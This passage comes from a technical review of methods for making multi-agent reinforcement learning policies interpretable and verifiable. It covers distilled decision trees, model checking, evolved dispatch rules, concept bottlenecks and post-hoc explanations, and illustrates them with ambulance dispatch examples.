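The decision tree from Ingolstadt looks sensible, but an agency would want stronger evidence before relying on it. A person can read a small tree, and software can check a tree of almost any size because each path through it is a list of comparisons. Papers often treat these two benefits as one, but a tree with thousands of questions is too large for a person to read, even though software can still check it.

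Suppose the ambulance agency requires that a crew never leave a district with more than two expected calls an hour while the nearest free crew is over eight minutes away. Only one path in the four-leaf tree covers those conditions, and it ends in "stay", so the tree passes. The same kind of check on a neural network is NP-hard, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the network's size, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

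Checks like this test one decision at a time. A policy can pass all of them and still make a series of moves that each look acceptable but together leave the north of the city without cover for an hour. Ruling that out requires a model of how the city changes after each decision and much more computation, even when the policy is a tree.

### Four leaves and a bound on the loss

Most copying methods build a tree and then measure how much return it lost. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, tried to limit the loss in advance. All observations that reach the same leaf lead to the same action, so a tree loses little return if each leaf groups observations in which the same actions are valuable. RGMDT therefore treats building a tree as a clustering problem.

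For each observation, the method lists the expert's Q-values as a vector. It then compares vectors by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. In this invented example, a crew can stay or move:

| Values of staying and moving | Compared with | Cosine distance | Return lost in one of the two situations if they share a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
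| 10 and 9 | 9 and 10 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 10 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 0.62 | 8 |

A method that maximised fidelity would treat the last two rows alike, because in both one leaf must differ from the expert half the time, whereas cosine distance distinguishes the minor mistake from the serious one.

With several agents, each vector also covers what the others might observe and do. RGMDT grows the trees one level at a time and recalculates each agent's values using the trees its teammates have so far. The return gap then has this bound:

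$$R(\pi^*) - R(\mathcal{T}^L) \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\; n\,Q_{\max}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the average return, $\mathcal{T}^L$ is a set of trees with at most $L$ leaves each, and $n$ is the number of agents. $\epsilon$ is the average cosine distance between a vector and the centre of its cluster, and $Q_{\max}$ is the length of the longest vector. If $\epsilon$ stays the same, increasing the leaves from 4 to 32 lowers the bound by about 43%, and doubling the number of agents doubles the bound. Extra leaves should also reduce $\epsilon$, because smaller clusters are tighter.

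The theorem assumes a finite number of observations and actions and a balanced tree, and it relies on the expert's action values. The $O$ notation omits a constant whose value is unknown, so an agency couldn't use the formula to promise, for example, that response times will rise by at most ten seconds. The bound's dependence on $L$ is also doubtful. The proof derives a limit proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,Q_{\max}$ for one round of growing the tree, then adds a factor for further rounds without deriving it. The paper gives that factor in three different forms, and in one of them the bound grows with the number of leaves. It is safer to conclude that tighter clusters limit the loss.

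The experiments mainly used small mazes. In the hardest single-agent maze, a 10-by-10 grid with a limit of ten steps, RGMDT was the only method whose four-leaf tree completed the task. When two agents had to reach a target at the same moment, RGMDT succeeded with two leaves per agent, while every other method, including MAVIPER, failed. With four or more leaves, its reward came close to the expert's in both the single-agent and multi-agent tests.

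Very small trees probably work well in these mazes because the best target is always in the same corner, so a policy that mostly moves up and left will get near it. An ambulance policy, however, has to respond to demand that changes by the hour.

The trees are also harder to read than their size suggests, because each split can test a weighted sum of all the features, such as whether 0.6 times the minutes to the nearest crew, minus 1.3 times the expected calls, is above 2. When Chen, Mei and colleagues replaced these sums with ordinary CART splits in a multi-agent test, the mean reward fell from 42.0 to 26.2 and the agents no longer completed the task. Part of the four-leaf trees' performance therefore came from their more complicated splits.

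On Hopper, a single-agent task with a simulated one-legged robot, RGMDT's 64-node tree scored 777 and CART scored 449 when both had 80,000 training samples. With 800,000 samples, RGMDT's tree scored 459 and CART scored 461. The comparison omits the expert's score, so it doesn't show the return gap, which is the difference between the expert's return and the tree's.

### Checking trees that nobody could read

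Farooq and Iqbal used trees for verification instead. In their 2026 study, five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets and send each other messages chosen from 128 codes. The researchers copied each drone's neural policy into a tree of depth 15, which matched the network's action in 97.9% of situations. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, far too many for a person to keep in mind.

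Hand-designed features improved the trees' fidelity more than extra depth did. Using the drones' raw observations, trees of depth 15 reached a fidelity of only 78.2%. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, a tree of depth ten reached 91.2%. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 with these features added 0.4 percentage points and more than doubled the number of nodes.

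The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that works through the reachable states and calculates how likely a given outcome is. They specified 18 properties, and the trees met 16, including all five that concerned safety. For comparison, the researchers also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Requirement | Trees | Original networks |
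|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep a safe distance throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% (failed) | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% (failed) | Not reported |

A model of all five drones would be too large, so PRISM checked two at a time. The sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities can't be lower than the overall collision probability, provided that each pair's figure is correct. But each figure depends on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 test runs. The result is therefore an estimate, and Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that it is a proof.

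Their margin of safety is smaller than they suggest, though. They calculate that errors in the statistical model could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, which contradicts their conclusion that the total would stay well below 1%. Larger teams could also fail the test even when every pair looks safe. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 0.03% chance of colliding, the sum is 1.35%.

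PRISM checked only the trees, and the networks may behave differently. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions and an episode lasts $H$ steps, the network's failure probability is at most the tree's plus $H\varepsilon$. Here the bound is $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound below 1%, the trees would have to match the networks in about 99.997% of decisions. The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulations, which could have been run without the trees.

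An agency could avoid this problem by deploying the trees themselves. The estimated collision risk would then be 0.25%. The table's figure of 0.3% is higher because it includes random deviations from each tree's chosen action. The estimate assumes that drones start in random positions, so the agency would have to repeat the check if the drones all took off from one place.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes on paths that lead towards collisions for human auditors to review. An auditor can read that many nodes, but has to trust the software to have picked the right ones.

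It may also be possible to check learned policies without first extracting trees. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) combines learned policies with a model checker for games in which agents take turns. This method scales better than checking the whole system as one model.

### Cutting a large tree down

Another approach is to start with a large tree and remove unnecessary branches. Ringer and Tokic tried this on single-agent control tasks, starting with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The unpruned trees already showed both the 44% loss on the running robot and the gain over the expert in the moon-landing task.

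Their most successful pruning method works as follows:

1. Run the tree in the simulator and count how often it uses each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the average reward is still high enough.
4. If it isn't, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

In most tasks, the reward fell gradually down to a certain size and then dropped sharply. For balancing a pole, the method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without any loss. A version of the moon landing with continuous controls gave a less orderly curve:

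| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

Stopping pruning at the first large drop in performance would have missed the 32-leaf tree, which is smaller and performs better than the 116-leaf tree. Some of the recovery may be luck, since the reported spreads range from about 90 to 165 points, so retesting the chosen tree on fresh episodes would be sensible.

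Pruning rarely used branches is riskier for emergency services. A branch that handles floods might be used only once in several years, so removing it would hardly change the average reward in ordinary simulations. The reward check would prevent its removal only if the simulator included enough floods.

### Many features and many actions

Policies with many inputs and actions are harder to copy in a readable form. SILVER, a single-agent method from 2025, works for tasks with two actions. It calculates each feature's Shapley value, the average change in the policy's output when that feature becomes known. It then sorts situations into two groups by these values, finds points on the border between the groups, and fits a formula to those points.

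Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, explain that this fails with more actions because a border point may lie close to several groups at once, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. They instead run the network at each border point to get its action.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the border points. It records what the expert does over 1,000 episodes and fits a tree or a formula to all of that data. It now uses Shapley values only to describe the policy, so the copying is plain imitation. For Atari games, a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers.

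All the tests involved a single agent. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has nine actions, the trees matched two experts almost exactly. In *Road Runner*, which has 18, their returns were 98.9% of one expert's and 102.7% of another's. A third expert always took the same action in both games, so copying it was trivial. Linear regression scored almost nothing in *Road Runner*. It predicts the number of an action, so if actions 2 and 6 are both likely, it may choose action 4, which could be quite different from either.

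In the moon-landing task, higher fidelity again did not guarantee a higher return. For one expert, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of situations but earned 45.6% of the network's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action separately, agreed in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

ReShap therefore shows that trees can handle many actions, but not that people can read the resulting trees. The paper shows its trees only to depth three to keep them legible, but the reported returns are for the full trees. In the Atari games, a typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 means. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It doesn't arise in the moon-landing task, where the features are quantities such as speed and angle.

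The researchers also asked 50 people to work out a tree's action in four situations from *Ms. Pac-Man*. The participants seem to have read the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, so their answers are weak evidence about ReShap. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fits the earlier tree, but the ReShap paper's example path through its own tree uses other features and much smaller thresholds.

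### Is depth six a real limit?

Chen, Mei and colleagues call trees of depth less than six "naturally interpretable" and cite the MAVIPER paper as support. In that paper, Milani and colleagues wrote only that small trees "are considered interpretable". They set a maximum depth of six but didn't test that limit on people.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), which concerns classification, cites a suggested limit of five to nine items for human understanding and finds that trees of depth up to 20 produce explanations well beyond it. A path through a tree of depth six has at most six questions, but the whole tree can have 63. This gives some indirect support for depth six as a plausible limit for a dispatcher, who follows one path, but not for an auditor, who has to read the whole tree.

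Trees probably become harder to read gradually as they get deeper, with no sharp cut-off. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes research in which models became less interpretable as the number of mental operations needed to follow them increased. But a tree can also be too small. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), a tree that classified mushrooms with a single question about smell revealed little about the network it copied, while one with an average path of about six questions was more informative.

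Readability also depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants tried to predict an agent's actions. Those who saw a tree did significantly better than those who saw a text explanation, but participants preferred to use text. People with more computer science experience were more favourable to trees. The study didn't compare trees of different sizes, so it can't confirm a limit of six. An agency could find its own limit by timing its dispatchers on trees of several depths and counting their mistakes.

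### Reading several trees at once

Even if depth six were a justified limit for one tree, it wouldn't be justified for a team of trees. In Ingolstadt, each of the seven traffic lights had a tree with up to 16 leaves, which fits on a page, but together the trees had up to $16^7$, or about 268 million, combinations of leaves. Many of these combinations can't occur, but the rest are still too many for a person to read.

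Smaller trees are easier to read, but they may make the team behave worse. Milani and colleagues point out that separately trained trees are especially unreliable at coordination when they are shallow. Joint training can improve coordination, but one crew's tree still doesn't show what the other crews will do.

Software is better suited to finding out how trees interact. Running two copies of the four-leaf ambulance tree together would soon reveal the flaw that sends both crews north. When a harm involves only two agents, checking the trees in pairs keeps the work manageable. The seven traffic lights form 21 pairs, each with up to 256 combinations of leaves, for a total of at most 5,376.

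Ambulance cover is harder to check because it depends on every crew. If crews A and B are both away from the north 10% of the time, the chance that all the crews are away could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Narrowing that range requires a model of all the crews together, the kind Farooq and Iqbal avoided by considering agents in pairs. Marzari and colleagues still list multi-agent systems among the open challenges for verification.

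## Can multi-agent policies be made readable from the start?

Copying a neural policy into trees requires training the neural policy first, and the trees may imitate decisions that make sense only for the network. Training a readable policy directly on the reward avoids both problems. Some direct methods produce rules that a person can read in full, while others keep a neural network and make only part of it readable.

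### Evolved rules for ambulance dispatch

Genetic programming is a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random formulas, tests each one in a simulator, and recombines and alters the best to make the next generation. MacLachlan, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Emergency Medical Dispatch Policies via Genetic Programming*, applied it to five decisions that dispatchers make:

1. whether to send an ambulance to a new emergency at once;
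2. which ambulance to send;
3. whether a crew that has just become free should go to a waiting emergency or return to base;
4. which waiting emergency it should go to;
5. which base it should return to.

The researchers worked with Wellington Free Ambulance, their local service in New Zealand, to approximate current practice with a simple rule for each decision. One rule sends the nearest ambulance, and another always sends a free crew to a waiting emergency. They then evolved replacement rules that use arithmetic and "if" statements to combine features such as travel time and the number of urgent calls waiting.

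They tested the evolved rules on 500 new simulated days for each of 44 road networks, in three groups. The table gives average response times, weighted so that urgent emergencies count for more (lower is better):

| Decisions with evolved rules | EGL (few urgent calls) | EGL-G (many urgent calls) | HFE (many urgent calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 3.96 | 3.80 |
| 1: send at once? | 0.48 | 4.31 | 6.97 |
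| 2: which ambulance? | 0.36 | 4.00 | 3.82 |
| 3: emergency or base? | 0.48 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| 4: which emergency? | 0.27 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| 5: which base? | 0.36 | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| All five | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

Evolving all five rules cut the weighted response time on the HFE networks by 69%. Evolving only the third cut it by 62%, so most of the gain came from learning when to hold a free crew back. The hand-designed rule never does this, although MacLachlan and colleagues note that real services do. The baseline was therefore probably weaker than real dispatchers on the decision that mattered most, and a simple handwritten rule for holding crews back might have achieved much of the gain. The study also used synthetic data, and it had no neural policy for comparison, so it can't show how much interpretability reduced performance.

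People can read the evolved rules directly. One rule for the third decision, simplified for crews with advanced skills, is simple enough for anyone in a dispatch room to follow. It sends a crew that can transport patients whenever an urgent emergency is waiting. It sends a crew that can't transport patients only if another crew is also waiting for backup.

One of the best rules for the fourth decision doesn't use urgency and instead favours emergencies where sending a crew helps keep the rest of the fleet available. A service might well reject such a rule, and it can do so because it can see that urgency is missing. But the formulas can be up to eight levels deep, which can make them much harder to read.

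### A tree for each of twelve agents

Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, evolved decision trees for a simulated battle between two teams of twelve. Evolution chose each tree's questions, and the agents learned the action for each leaf from experience. The researchers tried evolving one set of questions for the whole team, one for each group of agents, and one for each agent. They ran each version ten times and measured how often the resulting team eliminated all its opponents in 100 new episodes:

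| Questions evolved for | Average of ten runs | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole team | 51% | 0% | 99% |
| Each group | 75% | 38% | 100% |
| Each agent | 81% | 1% | 98% |

The opponents acted at random, so even the best runs provide little evidence of how good the trees were. The comparison with a human-designed tree, which eliminated no opponents, is also weak because the researchers had written only its questions and deliberately left it incomplete. Adding this tree to the starting population made no statistically significant difference.

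The paper shows one tree with 13 questions, and its behaviour is easy to describe. The agent moves around the enemy, attacks from behind and tends to stay off the front line. The agent reached one of the tree's leaves so rarely in training that the action there is effectively random. An emergency service using such a tree could have the same problem with a branch for floods. However, its staff could find the branch and write in a sensible action, which they could not do in a neural network because it has no such branch.

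### Networks with a readable part

Other researchers have kept the neural network and restricted its structure. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, started from QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a team value through a network that nobody can read. They replaced that network with a sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = f_0(s) + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)$$

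Here $s$ is the state, each $f_i$ is a curve for one agent, each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair, and the weights $\alpha$ are called credits. People can plot every curve and surface. In a food-gathering game, two agents had credits of 0.02 and 0.03 individually but 0.10 as a pair, which suggests their value to the team came mainly from working together.

Liu and colleagues tested NA²Q on 12 scenarios from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each unit is an agent. NA²Q was at or near the top in all of them, and it learned the hardest ones, where QMIX mostly failed. Adding terms for groups of three improved performance further, but the researchers stopped at pairs to keep the model interpretable, because larger groups are hard to plot.

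The agents don't use this sum when they act. Each picks the action with the highest value according to its own recurrent network, which remains a black box. A dispatcher could therefore see how much a crew's move was worth to the team, but not why the crew chose it. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 190 for a fleet of 20 ambulances. NA²Q shares QMIX's difficulty with the two crews at one depot, because no term in its sum may fall when an agent's own value rises.

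*MIXRTs*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), makes the agent itself more readable by replacing its network with soft decision trees. An ordinary tree sends each observation down one path, while a soft tree sends it down every path and gives each path a weight. If the first question splits an observation 70/30, and the next two split it 60/40 and 50/50, the four leaves get weights of 42%, 28%, 15% and 15%, and all four contribute to the agent's values. These gradual splits let the tree learn by small adjustments, as a neural network does.

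The readable parts of the trees are the weights at each split, which show which features matter. But every split uses all the features, along with a memory of earlier observations that has no plain meaning. A dispatcher would probably struggle to work through one of these trees by hand, and the method combines several to improve performance. The paper describes its results as competitive with QMIX and similar methods, and reports very good policies for the easy scenarios in particular.

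A third design makes the effect of each input visible. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, simulated three mobile devices that share three base stations. Every device runs a copy of the same policy, which scores each possible action $a$ as a weighted sum of the inputs $x_k$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_k \theta_{a,k}(x)\, x_k$$

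Some policies score each action by adding up weighted inputs, as a points score does, but their weights $\theta_{a,k}(x)$ depend on the situation. Suppose an ambulance policy uses a neural network with three layers of 256 units to choose the weights. For the action "stay", it gives a weight of 3 to the number of expected calls and −0.5 to the distance in minutes from the nearest crew. With two expected calls and a crew eight minutes away, the score is $3 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 8 = 2$, and anyone can see how much each input contributed. An hour later the weights might be 1 and 0.5. The explanation shows how the inputs produced the score, but not why the network chose those weights.

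The self-explaining policy had an average return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best simple rule. The comparison between the networks is fairly clean because they were similar in size and learned with the same algorithm. Nowosadko and colleagues also penalised weights that changed abruptly between similar situations, which makes the explanations more consistent. Returns fell as they increased this penalty, so the self-explaining policy performs about as well as an ordinary network only when the penalty is mild.

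### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck first estimates a set of meaningful quantities, then chooses an action from those estimates alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the example of two agents that collide. Their estimates may show which agent misestimated its teammate's position.

For an ambulance crew, one concept might be the number of minutes until another crew could cover the north. A dispatcher who knew that a bridge was closed could correct this number and let the policy choose again. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes policies that people can correct this way. These policies outperformed ordinary MARL policies in games of tag between teams of two, three and five robots. Some versions let information bypass the concepts, which weakens the guarantee that the concepts explain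 the action.

The main attraction of a strict bottleneck is the guarantee that the action can change only if the concepts change. The satellite agents in the *VERA* study had no such guarantee, because they could bypass their named quantities. The networks before and after a strict bottleneck are still opaque, so a dispatcher can see that the policy predicts cover in twelve minutes but not how it calculated that figure.

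Someone also has to choose the concepts in advance. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Escaping Local Views* by letting the agents learn their own concepts. The researchers then labelled each concept by the part of the observation it helped most to reconstruct. For example, "concept 9" corresponded to a particular enemy unit, but only in one training run. Each concept is a list of numbers, so it may carry information that its label doesn't cover.

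Sun and colleagues' agents won more than 90% of battles in one of the hardest StarCraft scenarios, where QMIX levelled off at a much lower win rate. Performance there dropped sharply when they allowed only eight concepts, which suggests that a list short enough to remember may be too short for a hard task.

The comparison with QMIX doesn't show that the bottleneck itself improved performance. The new agents also earned a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and without it they did far worse in the same scenario. They also appear to use a summary of every agent's concepts when they act, while QMIX's agents have only their own observations.

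### Rules proposed by a language model

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used rules in ordinary language as the readable part of their system in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*. The system has a single planner, so it isn't MARL, but all three test tasks are allocation problems.

Two of the tasks, based on vital-sign data from Uganda and from Boston, involve allocating five wireless monitors among hospital patients. A new patient arrives at every step and must receive a monitor. Once all five are in use, the planner has to take one away from another patient, preferably someone stable. In the third task, the planner decides when to issue a limited number of public heat alerts over a season. Consecutive alerts become less effective.

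The system makes each decision in three steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules.
2. A trained neural network selects one of them.
3. The language model turns the selected rule into an action and writes a short explanation.

One heat rule, for example, is to issue a warning if the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings are left. Only the network in the second step learns from experience. Its reward is the task's reward plus a bonus based on the language model's own answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rule alone is enough to work out the right action.

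Tec and colleagues compared the system with PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based. After 2,000 training steps each, their system did better on all three tasks. When PPO had 100,000 steps, their system still did better on both monitoring tasks but not on heat alerts.

The comparison at equal steps probably favors the new system too much. Under the published settings, PPO collects 2,048 steps before it first updates its policy. If those settings applied here, PPO had learned nothing by step 2,000. Simulated steps also take little compute for PPO, so the longer run better shows what an agency would give up. However, the main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and a current model might propose better rules.

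Performance was worse when the language model followed a single rule of its own without the trained network, and when the network selected from loose reasoning instead of structured rules. Removing the bonus for clear rules made the rules vaguer but left the task reward about the same in the heat task.

In a survey, 40 people compared the system's rule-based explanations with those of a language model that reasoned step by step without the selected rules. Both kinds of explanation came from language models, and participants didn't know which was which. Most preferred the rule-based explanations, especially in the monitoring task, where 42.4% of responses identified invented content in the step-by-step explanations and far fewer did so for the rule-based ones. The survey didn't test whether participants could predict the system's next decision or catch a bad one.

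The network that selects the rule is itself opaque, and its choice can settle the outcome. Two of the example heat rules in the paper can conflict:

- On a weekday with a heat index above 95°F, don't issue a warning unless the weekend forecast is above 100°F.
- If five or fewer warnings remain, give priority to issuing one when the heat index is above 98°F.

On a Tuesday at 99°F, with four warnings left and a mild weekend ahead, the first rule leads to no warning and the second leads to a warning. The explanation will include whichever rule the network selected, but not why it rejected the other. The language model also writes new rules for every decision, so an auditor has no fixed policy to approve. A person can follow the last part of the reasoning, but the system as a whole is still a black box.

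A language model could instead write the entire policy as a program before deployment. Auditors could read and test the same code that would make the decisions, and the language model would have no further role. The evolved dispatch formulas already have this advantage, because each is a small program that stays the same from day to day. But a long program would be no easier to read than a large tree, so it would need a similar size limit.

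### Is direct training less reliable than copying?

A common objection is that direct training is unstable and produces worse policies than distillation, and there is good reason to expect this. In distillation, a neural expert recommends an action for every situation, whereas in direct training the reward only measures how well a whole sequence of actions turned out. Strict yes-or-no questions make direct training harder still, because moving a threshold from 8 minutes to 8.1 usually changes nothing, so the learner can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

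Teams have an additional problem when their members change policies at the same time. In the earlier example of two crews with one question each, the team scores 6 if both crews always drive to the busy zone. Either crew could raise the score to 9 by switching to the quiet zone. But if both switch at once, the score falls to 4 and both have a reason to switch back, so the score can alternate between 6 and 4 indefinitely. If they take turns, the first switch brings the score to 9, the best possible for trees of this size. Direct training therefore has an advantage here over copying for fidelity, as long as the crews don't both change at once.

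The evolved policies are unstable. On one road network, evolving only the first dispatch decision gave an average score of 29.04 (lower is better), compared with 2.85 for the hand-designed rules. Some of the evolved rules did not send backup, which left crews stuck at emergencies. But when MacLachlan and colleagues evolved all five rules together, the average on the same network was 0.84 and varied little across 30 runs. Among the battle teams with separately evolved trees, one run in ten almost never won, while seven won more than 90% of their episodes.

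An agency with a simulator could repeat the training and keep the best policy, as long as it tested that policy on new episodes. HYDRAVIPER selects its distilled trees in a similar way. Unreliable training may therefore increase computing time more than it reduces final performance.

The claim that direct training produces worse policies has less support. Vos and Verwer found direct training competitive with imitation, but only for single agents. In *MIXRTs*, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier soft trees trained directly did well on simple single-agent tasks but not on complex team tasks. The two evolutionary studies didn't include distilled policies, so they can't show whether direct training does worse than distillation for teams. The partly readable networks often performed as well as black boxes, but they are still largely unreadable.

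An agency should also be able to combine the two approaches. Crespi and colleagues added a handwritten tree to their starting population, and the agency could add distilled trees in the same way. Evolution could then adjust those trees to increase the team's return.

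## Can explanations make a black-box policy understandable enough?

All the methods so far give an agency a different policy to run. An agency that already has a well-tested neural policy might prefer to keep it and explain its decisions afterwards. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for this approach, called direct interpretability, which means studying a trained network without redesigning it or extracting a simpler model from it.

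Poupart and colleagues argue mainly that studying the trained network scales better than the alternatives. They think that building readability into a policy makes it rigid and often lowers its performance, and that distillation takes a lot of resources and struggles with complex policies. Studying the trained network avoids these problems and may also let engineers correct the network without retraining it. In earlier research, engineers made an agent favour a different goal by adjusting its network's internal signals, and Poupart and colleagues suggest making teams more cooperative in the same way.

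These research directions are proposals, and Poupart and colleagues call them speculative. They also acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and that nobody has a set of correct explanations to test them against.

Their argument matters most where a readable policy would perform worse, as small trees did in cooperative navigation but not in the traffic tests. An agency facing that loss in performance has good reason to ask whether explanations would be enough.

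### Dividing credit between two crews

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's result among its members. The method compares the team's return with and without an agent, for every possible combination of teammates, and averages the differences. For crew A in a team of two, the credit is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

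where $v$ is the return when only the crews in brackets follow their trained policies, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the return when neither does.

In the earlier example of two crews at one depot, the return is −20 if exactly one goes north, −30 if both stay and −31 if both go. The trained policies send A and keep B. To calculate the credits, someone has to decide what an "absent" crew does instead:

| Absent crew | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(A,B)$ | A's credit | B's credit |
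|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | −30 | −20 | −30 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Stays or goes at random | −25.25 | −25.5 | −25 | −20 | 2.375 | 2.875 |

If absent crews stay put, B gets no credit, because B's policy is also to stay. If they act at random, B gets slightly more credit than A, because B reliably avoids the worst outcome. Both calculations are correct, but they would give a dispatcher opposite impressions of which crew mattered.

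The same problem appears in experiments. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, calculated Shapley values for agents that harvest apples together. The team earned about 450 reward units, and switching from idle replacements to ones that copied a random teammate changed the credits by an average of 73.1 units. They recommend idle replacements because randomly moving agents damage the apple trees. Idle replacements suit that task, but they would undervalue an ambulance crew whose job is to wait.

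Their most useful result came from removing an agent with almost no credit from the team of six. The total reward stayed about the same, so the agent was superfluous, as its low credit had indicated. But Shapley values of this kind are averages over many episodes, so they can't justify a particular action, as Heuillet and colleagues point out.

### Finding the decisions that mattered

A dispatcher who receives forty recommendations in a shift might want to know which ones deserve attention. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each agent a second network, called a mask, that determines when the agent follows its policy and when it acts at random. The mask should learn to allow random actions only where they do little harm, so the decisions left to the policy are the critical ones.

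To test how much the decisions each method had marked as critical mattered, Maliha and Hougen randomised the actions at those decisions. Across four games, the reward fell by 15.0% to 16.2% with their method and by 10.1% to 14.9% with four other methods. A larger fall suggests that the marked decisions mattered more.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Maliha and Hougen train the masks together with the policies, so this isn't a purely post-hoc explanation. The agents trained with different methods also started with different rewards, and a larger fall could mean a policy was more fragile. Maliha and Hougen are also inconsistent, first treating a larger fall as better and then praising MAGIC-MASK for having the smallest.

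After something has gone wrong, an agency would want to know where the trouble began. The agent that visibly fails first may only be reacting to another agent's mistake. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trace failures in two stages:

1. They measure how unstable each agent's policy is when its observation changes slightly, and flag the first agent that leaves its normal range.
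2. They use the critic from training to find which teammate's actions had a strong and growing effect on the flagged agent. They then repeat the search from that teammate until they find no stronger source.

In one five-agent episode, the researchers forced agent 3 to act badly from step 5, but agent 1 triggered the first alarm at step 7. The method's second stage correctly traced the problem back to agent 3. Across a navigation game and StarCraft battles, the full method identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of episodes. The first stage alone did so in 84.0% to 99.1%, so it accounted for most of the correct identifications. When the first stage wrongly flagged an agent further along the chain, the second stage corrected 40.1% to 70.8% of these errors.

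An agency that wanted to use this method would have to keep the critic after training or fit a substitute. The method also assumes that each failure has a single source, as it did in these tests. In the earlier capacity-sharing case, where each agent asked for too much because the others did, the failure would have no single source.

### Rules and sentences about a network

Other explanations describe the network with a simpler model, but the network still makes the decisions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded what two warehouse robots did and searched for the shortest set of logical rules that fitted the records. One rule is that a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

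The rules are easy to read but cover little of the robots' behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules implied the action the robot took. This figure rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, and was generally lower in larger warehouses. The measure is generous, because a rule set that recommended every action in every situation would score 100%. The rules for loading a shelf were much more reliable than those for moving, so an agency could perhaps trust such rules for some actions but not others.

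Comparing the agents' rules was more informative. In a game where two agents defend a target, the defenders' rules differed almost as much from each other as from their opponent's. The researchers suggest that the defenders had divided the work, for example by each covering a different landmark. An operator who read only one agent's rules could easily miss this.

Language models can turn such rules into ordinary sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled an agent's behaviour into a decision tree, then had a language model explain the path through the tree for the current situation.

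The path made a large difference in a simulated rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. When this strategy and the more obvious one of clearing rubble immediately led to the same move, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases with the path and in none without it. Without the path, it attributed the move to the more obvious strategy, which was plausible but wrong.

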